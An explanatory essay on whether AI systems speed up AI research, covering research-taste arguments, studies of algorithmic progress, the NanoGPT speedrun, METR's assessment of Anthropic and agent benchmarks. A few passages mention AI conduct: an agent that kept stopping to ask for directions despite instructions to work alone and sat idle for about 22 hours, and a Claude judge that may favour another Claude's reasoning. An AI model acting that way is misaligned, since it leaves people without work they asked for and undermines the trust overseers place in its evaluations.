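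Davidson's published assumptions implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research progress four times faster. To check this, Davidson used a survey of AI researchers done for AI 2027, which suggested that a lab staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median ones. Greenblatt's conversion implies that an AI needs about 2.3 tenfold increases in effective training compute to improve from a median researcher to a top one. Each tenfold increase would therefore make progress only 2.2 times faster.

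If each tenfold gain makes progress four times faster, six of them make it about 4,100 times faster, compared with about 110 times if each makes it 2.2 times faster. Davidson called the discrepancy fairly big and said the original model might have given quality too much weight.

However, 2.2 may be too low. Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs leave room for gains in copies and speed, so an AI that improved only in quality would need slightly less compute to cover the same distance. Davidson also found that, with the model's other assumptions, the lower figure would make doubling effective training compute less valuable than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong.

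A reader suggested to Davidson that the most intelligent researcher has a special advantage, because it can find ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before it. The second-best researcher doesn't have this advantage, so surveys that compare median researchers with top ones would mostly miss it. Davidson thought comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best might show whether the advantage exists.

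### Can research taste improve step by step?

In *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, argues that research taste could get a lot better. He uses the term for everything that determines how much a researcher learns per experiment, including thinking of the experiment and interpreting its result. Kokotajlo guesses that the best researchers have about ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small differences matter this much, minds with, say, 1,000 times the size or experience of a human brain should include some with far better taste than anyone alive. He would be surprised if the best of them were only ten times better.

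An AI with twice the research taste would make progress twice as fast from the same experiments, including progress on improving its own taste. The next doubling would come sooner than the last if it needed less than twice as much research. If the first doubling took a year and each doubling needed 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven. If each needed three times as much, the second and third would take 18 and 27 months. Kokotajlo calls the accelerating case a "Tastularity", and doesn't claim to know which case is real.

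There is some evidence that researchers differ as much as he thinks. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. Similar claims about programmers are more controversial. Shockley counted papers and patents, which also depend on things like funding and persistence.

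Shockley explained the large differences in researchers' output as the product of several smaller ones. In his account, publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop and write it up. A researcher who is 50% better at each would publish about 25 times as much. If he is right, the enormous gap between researchers is weak evidence that any single ability, such as taste, could improve enormously. But an AI would need to be only a third better than a person at each ability to be ten times as productive, and a company could work on the abilities one at a time.

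Grace's point about mutations also applies to Kokotajlo's argument. The best researchers may just have fewer faults in the same design, and improvement by removing faults ends when none are left. That limit could still be far above the best living person if everyone carries hundreds of slightly harmful mutations.

A more practical objection is that an AI can't develop taste without seeing how experiments turn out. Kokotajlo writes that a researcher with enough taste might not need new experiments, because it could infer the answers from old ones. But *You can't skip exploration*, by Oliver Sourbut, argues that even the fastest and best reasoner, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to run experiments to find out details that nobody knows. Sourbut thinks an AI could choose better experiments by seeing many more results, by learning more from each result than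 people do, or by thinking for a very long time about each choice. He expects sharply diminishing returns from long thought. He also suggests that an AI might get a good start from existing research records and interviews with researchers.

Greenblatt proposed something similar in reply to Kokotajlo. A company could train an AI to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, then skip new experiments whose results the AI can already predict with confidence. No human could practise on that many, since a researcher who closely follows one experiment a week sees about 500 in ten years.

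The predictions could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and its AI judges each one correctly 80% of the time. The AI would approve 80 of the good ideas and 180 of the bad ones. Of those 260 ideas, 31% would succeed, compared with 10% if the lab chose at random, so the lab would get about three times as many improvements per experiment. The lab would need far more ideas to choose from, but extra copies of the AI could supply them cheaply. The AI would probably be least reliable about experiments unlike any in its training data, and those are the ones most likely to test a really new idea.

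## Has AI advanced through a few large ideas or many small ones?

Anthropic holds that most AI progress is incremental. If so, an AI could take over AI research even if it were bad at judging really new ideas. If progress instead depends on a few ideas as large as the Transformer, that AI would eventually run out of small improvements, and thinking faster would only make it run out sooner.

### How much came from the Transformer

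According to one estimate, better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer and swapped one part at a time for an alternative, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights during training) or the method for encoding word order. After each swap, they measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token.

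Most swaps changed the computation needed for training by less than a factor of two, and the improvements overlapped. Together with the Transformer design itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other untested changes, the team could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this size.

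They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest quality to 29 times at a better one. Each tenfold increase in computation removed about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. At these rates, the Transformer's advantage multiplies by about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its training computation.

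The second large gain came from a better rule for dividing training computation between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in computation into model size. With ten times the computation, their rule makes the model 5.4 times as big and uses 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule makes both about 3.2 times as large. The two rules work about equally well in the small training runs on which OpenAI based its advice, but Chinchilla works better in larger ones.

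The table shows the team's estimates for a training run of typical size for notable models in 2023. Because gains multiply, the last column converts them into doublings, which can be added together.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Balancing model size and text better | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
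| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures are for training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than the LSTM runs they are based on. If the difference between the two curves were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, though the two changes would still account for most of it.

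These results undermine a common reason for believing that AI has advanced through many small ideas, which is that efficiency seems to improve smoothly from year to year. As companies train larger models, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of increasingly large models with the same design would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

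Large ideas may also get easier to recognise as computing power grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100 times, instead of 1,000 times for a well-built one, so a researcher would need little taste to see its value. Somebody would still have to think of the design. The Chinchilla rule needed less imagination, because researchers found it by carefully measuring how models of different sizes respond to more text. A human-level AI with enough chips could probably make those measurements.

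### The case for better data

The Transformer explains less of the recent progress, since every leading model already uses it. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. Its best guess is that software progress makes models ten times as efficient each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Better data could explain part of the difference.

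In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by training small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. Training was 12 times as efficient with the newest text as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest design as with the oldest. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text that would improve a model most.

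This work suits a fast AI of ordinary talent, which could filter the text in thousands of ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. But the comparison starts with GPT-2, after the Transformer's invention, and the scores come from ten fairly easy tests. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

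### The NanoGPT speedrun

Published papers leave out most of the small steps in research. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows more of them. Contestants compete to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. Anyone can start from the current record-holder's code, change something and submit the result. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

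In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a classification of all 77 records by how deep the idea behind each one was. A METR researcher sorted them with help from an AI coding tool.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using an existing library | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of text per training step in three phases |
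| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of an old one | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes sped it up by a further factor of only about 1.5. The shallow and moderate changes therefore provided almost 90% of the doublings in speed. Gundlach and colleagues credited nearly the same share to two large changes.

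The contest's rules explain much of the difference. Contestants began with a Transformer, so its invention could not be among the records. The model also stays small, which excludes ideas that help only at scale. The two results are compatible if AI research produces a very large idea every several years and many small ones in between.

The contest also makes small changes look more powerful than they would be at the frontier, because a company ahead of everyone else has fewer finished ideas to import. METR sorted the records a second time, by where the ideas came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. One record cut the time by 30% just by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool that other people had already done the hard work of building.

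Contestants relied more on their own ideas as they ran out of existing ones to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds, and that many of the improvements were not published anywhere else. Still, the roughly 19 later inventions together sped up training only about as much as Muon alone.

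People outside the contest see the records but not the failed attempts, so they can't tell whether deep ideas are hard to find or people have neglected them. Contestants may have tried a hundred deep ideas for each one that worked, or they may have hardly tried any because changing a setting was easier.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two of the gains were about 1%, one from replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other from combining two operations on the chip. A third agent improved how the chip reads its memory. The fourth, Station, changed the training schedule and found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

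METR rated all four AI records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But most of the later human records were not inventions either. Four of those picked at random would have about a 17% chance of including no inventions, so the AI records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The agents' makers also didn't disclose how much computing power they used, how many attempts failed or how much the human partners contributed. In later tests, which gave a clearer result, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to produce new ideas without human records to build on.

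### A deep idea that spread

The Muon optimizer cut the speedrun record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Each training step produces a table of proposed changes to a layer's weights. The table is a sum of simpler patterns, and a few strong ones often dominate. If three patterns have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, the weights change almost entirely according to the first. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) explains that Muon sets every strength to 1, so the network also learns from the weak patterns. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

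Muon came out of a contest on a tiny model and became the main optimizer for some of the largest models with published training methods, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, now includes it.

It is less clear how much Muon helps. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared it with a carefully tuned version of AdamW, the previous standard. Muon's speed-up fell from about 1.4 times for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. They also found that changing one AdamW setting, the size of its steps, could make training up to twice as fast as with a popular older recipe. This very shallow change gave a bigger gain than any of the new optimizers they tested.

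*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline. In its experiments, Muon kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when researchers adjusted its settings correctly for each size. If that is right, a deep idea can appear to give almost no benefit at scale until researchers do the shallow work of tuning it.

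Small changes to a deep idea can also help as much as the idea itself. Apte changed a few lines of Muon so that the steady shrinking of the weights during training weakens as the steps get smaller. A model with 932 million weights then reached the same loss in 30% fewer steps. But Apte used the same settings for both versions, which Wen and colleagues warn can favour one method over another.

### The apple-picking model

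An AI that finds only shallow improvements could still make a lot of progress before running out of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while the AI picks faster and more cheaply but only up to a certain height.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the AI can reach 60 of them. For each unit of spending, people find apples at a rate of 10% of those left on the tree, and the AI at a rate of 50% of those left within its reach.

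| Units of spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 38 |
| 5 | 39 | 55 |
| 10 | 63 | 60 |
| 20 | 86 | 60 |

The AI is far ahead at first, but people overtake it after about nine units. An AI ten times faster would pick its 60 apples almost at once and then stop. More copies wouldn't help either, because they would all reach the same height. Only an improvement in quality, meaning an AI that can reach higher, gets past the limit.

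A company with these numbers does best by spending its first 3.6 units on AI, which picks 50 apples. After that, the remaining low apples are so sparse that people find more per unit of spending. The company ends up about 3.4 units ahead of one that used only people, and the lead never grows. By contrast, in most economic models of automated research, a better AI speeds up progress permanently. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI to bring a jump and then run into diminishing returns. They estimated that in March 2026 an agent could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a week, but that running it again would not produce another week's worth of improvement.

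AI research differs from other fields because its discoveries make the next AI better at finding ideas. Suppose each idea brings two more within reach. One idea then leads to two, then four, and progress continues without human help. If it takes two ideas to bring one more within reach, ten ideas lead to five, then two or three, and progress stops after about 20 ideas in total. So even an AI that starts with only shallow ideas could reach deep ones if there are enough ideas of every depth in between. Nobody has measured whether there are, and ideas may get harder to find as they get deeper.

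The model doesn't predict where the limit is, because it defines a low apple as whatever the AI can pick. By definition, a human-level research AI could reach as high as a competent researcher, which is much higher than the agents in the speedrun but perhaps lower than the people who invented the Transformer. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the cost of experiments and, as they acknowledge, the way one discovery makes others possible. Nobody could have made Apte's small change to Muon before somebody invented Muon. If each deep idea creates new low apples, a company could get a great deal from a fast AI of ordinary talent, as long as someone occasionally gave it a deep idea.

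## Do today's AI systems speed up AI research or add ideas to it?

At Anthropic, people already supply most of the important ideas, and AI does a growing share of the testing. The company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and AI is probably the main reason. It is harder to tell whether AI has also supplied ideas, and much of the evidence comes from contests in which agents work mostly alone.

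### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

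METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

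This result looks different when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with no lasting change in pace. The internal models released to staff since then make a one-time jump harder to believe.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide. Most of the team settled on about two for well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

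METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training computation as a cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period even without the extra help from AI. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

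Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the company could also have been more open about its pace. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private document's indicators.

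The public parts of the assessment mostly describe AI making people faster. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened. With AI, people now test far more ideas. In this account, the ideas still come from people. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

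But faster progress doesn't by itself show that anyone is working faster. Epoch AI linked faster progress to reasoning models, which came from a new way of training and improved two to three times as fast as other models. If an AI at Anthropic had invented a comparable training method, the benchmark scores could look much the same as if it had only helped people write code.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

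In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

For example, suppose an engineer used to finish one project a week with 1,000 lines of code. With AI she finishes two a week, and because code now takes so little effort to write, each includes extra tests, charts and tools that bring it to 4,000 lines. She merges eight times as much code but completes only twice as many projects.

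The extra code may still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people would not otherwise have done, so it did not save the company four years of work.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that writing eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, under each of several standard economic models. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before AI, which isn't true of the engineer's code in the example. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

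It is also hard to tell how much time people save on the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads", as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). If that work would otherwise have taken 26% of people's time, handing it over would let them do about 1.35 times as much as before. If much of it is extra work, like the 800 fixes, the gain is smaller.

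Anthropic also reports results from a test it gives every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude is far better than people at this job, but the job is tuning code toward a goal that somebody else has chosen, along with the way to measure it. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The starting code must also have plenty of room for improvement if a person can quadruple its speed in a day. Agents have gained much less on code that people have already spent months improving.

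### Faster staff and faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower, and METR treats the October polls as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times faster but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also found little evidence about risk in an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

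Even an accurate answer could mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a more precise measure, serial labour acceleration. This is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to get as much done without AI as they now do with it. People might give a higher number if asked how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, since they do some of those tasks only because AI has made them quick. They would also give a higher number if asked how many extra colleagues the AI is worth, because adding staff helps less than speeding up the existing staff by the same factor.

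Greenblatt then estimates how much AI progress would speed up if staff worked faster. He assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the speed of the staff and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. He also assumes that algorithms provide two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs provide the rest. If the staff become *s* times as fast and nothing else changes, overall progress speeds up by a factor of ⅔ × *s*^0.55 + ⅓.

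| Speed of staff | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (March poll) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (October polls) | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. To double overall progress, the staff would have to be 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3.

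METR's assessment came out months after Greenblatt's guess and makes it look too low. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling. Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power are equally important, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the staff's speed, so the staff must be four to nine times as fast. Several months of rapid progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

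That is close to the 12 in the October polls, but both numbers are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, Greenblatt's formula gives about four. The gap between four and ten depends mainly on how much harder the remaining ideas have become to find, which nobody outside Anthropic can estimate well while the figures on algorithmic progress stay secret.

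All of these calculations express AI's help as an equivalent speedup. If Claude gave a researcher an idea that would have taken her a month to find, Greenblatt's measure would count the idea as a speedup. So even if Anthropic's staff are ten times as fast in this sense, Claude could be contributing many ideas or none.

### What an agent can do with $10,000

Contests with a fixed goal can show more about an agent's ideas, because anyone can see what the agent changed. Several groups have tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun.

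In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to try out a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an agent. To estimate what people achieve for their money, METR interviewed two prolific contestants. Their answers implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which METR very roughly valued at $2,500. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 would keep up with people until it had spent $3,000 and made the program about 1.2% faster. After that, people would achieve more with the same budget.

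METR ran six agents, starting from a human record of about 86 seconds. After the agents had spent more than $10,000, which would buy roughly a 4% improvement from people, METR estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final programs. Training times and losses vary from run to run, and the agents had mistaken lucky runs for better methods. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR thinks only about 70% of their changes were good enough for the contest to accept.

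The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, while the human figure includes only labour. METR doesn't think cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, though, because the agents' gains levelled off, as the apple-picking model predicts. The test also leaves out working alongside AI, which is how most researchers use it. A person with a good agent might do much better than either alone.

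The AI company Intology had published a similar test called NanoGPT-Bench in May. An agent gets about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100 chips and no internet access. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

Because 2.7 days is only about 2% of five months, an agent that recovered even 5% of the human progress would have moved faster than all the contestants together. But the contestants presumably weren't working on it full time, and the agent's training data may have included some of their methods. The test also can't show much originality, because it measures how much of the human progress an agent can repeat.

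### Agents with and without human records

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, tested two AI agents on a version of the speedrun where contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings. The goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked on this for about two weeks in the spring, doing about 10,000 training runs and using 14,000 hours of chip time. The Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

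It is fair to object that the agents mostly built on human records, and Prime Intellect largely agrees. The agents could read other contestants' submissions, and the winning recipe included Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that a human contestant had published. The Opus agent had stopped working before it came across this method, and found it only because people restarted it. (It often stopped to ask for directions, despite clear instructions to carry on alone, and spent about 22 hours of its first session idle as a result.)

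Prime Intellect also ran a round in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, so the agents could not simply recombine published methods. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

This directly tested whether the agents could add an idea, and they failed. But they may have failed partly because they tested their ideas poorly. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents gave up on some promising directions too early. Muon can look much less useful with the wrong settings, so an agent that tests carelessly could discard a good idea.

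In August, Prime Intellect tried again without the human records. Agents using 18 models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the best human result was 2,600. They had no internet access and were told only that a better method existed. Prime Intellect made 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. For each model, it usually started three or more runs and continued only the most promising one after the first day. The table shows some of the results.

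| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Luck affects these results. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day. Fable 5's result is still impressive, because it saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. It kept finding improvements, but much more slowly.

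GPT-5.5 saved only 56 steps. In the spring, when it could read human submissions, the same model had reached 2,950 steps. It also had much more time and computing power then, as well as some help from people, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison. Still, the gap of almost 300 steps suggests that the spring results depended a lot on human ideas.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same successful changes, such as averaging the weights near the end of training, and all of these changes resembled published work. An agent without the internet could have remembered a method from its training data or worked it out independently, and the results don't show which. In either case, the best agents chose, combined and tuned known ideas.

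Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and can't tell whether it comes from the models or the contest. The agents had little reason to be original, because they started far behind the human record. Known methods could still have saved them hundreds of steps, and a new idea would have been a riskier use of an experiment. An agent that started from the record, with all the published methods already in place, would need a new idea more. METR's agents started from a human record and gained little.

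### Can AI choose the right experiment?

Fable 5 and Opus 5 won the August contest by learning more from each experiment, not by thinking faster or running more experiments. They lead even when every model gets the same number of experiments. This is research taste in Daniel Kokotajlo's broad sense, and the traces of the agents' work show some of what it involved.

Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change to the optimizer because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times, and did the full set of eight runs only when a result looked promising. After the recipe had changed, they also removed parts that no longer helped and retested ideas that had failed earlier. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could not improve the recipe with single changes, it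 began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together.

Some agents avoided compute-heavy experiments by building a small simulation first. Kimi K3 used one to find a nearly perfect version of a calculation inside Muon. It then tried this version in real training and dropped it because it made the model slightly worse.

So one AI can do better research than another without having more original ideas. AI companies have achieved this kind of quality improvement within months. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made many of the testing mistakes that Fable 5 and Opus 5 avoided in August. However, the speedrun rewards only taste within a fixed problem, where an agent gets the result of each experiment in minutes or hours. A company's researchers also have to decide which problems to work on, and feedback on those decisions is much slower.

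Anthropic has compared its models' judgement with that of its own researchers. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Other Claude models were shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Proposals from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

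The test uses only moments when people chose badly, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions and 100 are mistakes. A model that improves on 64 of the mistakes could still do worse on most of the other 900. The comparison between models is more useful, since they were all tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how well they would have worked, and a Claude judge may favour another Claude's reasoning.

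Anthropic's other example comes closer to a test of ideas. In a project published in April 2026, several Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

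The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than tune somebody else's method. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and a clear score lets agents make up for weak ideas by trying a lot of them. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. The agents found a good answer to the small version of the problem, but it did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so somebody still had to find one that would work on the models Anthropic uses.

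## Have AI systems made conceptual advances in mathematics?

A mathematical result can't fail to carry over in this way, because a valid proof stays valid. Nobody needs chips or a laboratory to test it, and mathematicians can also write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2026 AI settled hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. It may have done so by combining known tools quickly, trying more approaches than people have time for, or inventing new concepts. A new concept would be the clearest conceptual advance, though a surprising use of an old one can also change how people approach a problem.

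### The Jacobian conjecture

Squaring a number loses information, because 2 and −2 both give 4. But anyone who knows that the original number was close to 2 can recover it from its square, so squaring is "locally invertible" at 2. It is not locally invertible at zero, because 0.01 and −0.01 are equally close to zero and have the same square. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn several complex numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a rule is locally invertible everywhere, different inputs always give different outputs.

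In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is a rule for three numbers that gives the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), for three different inputs: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the rule.

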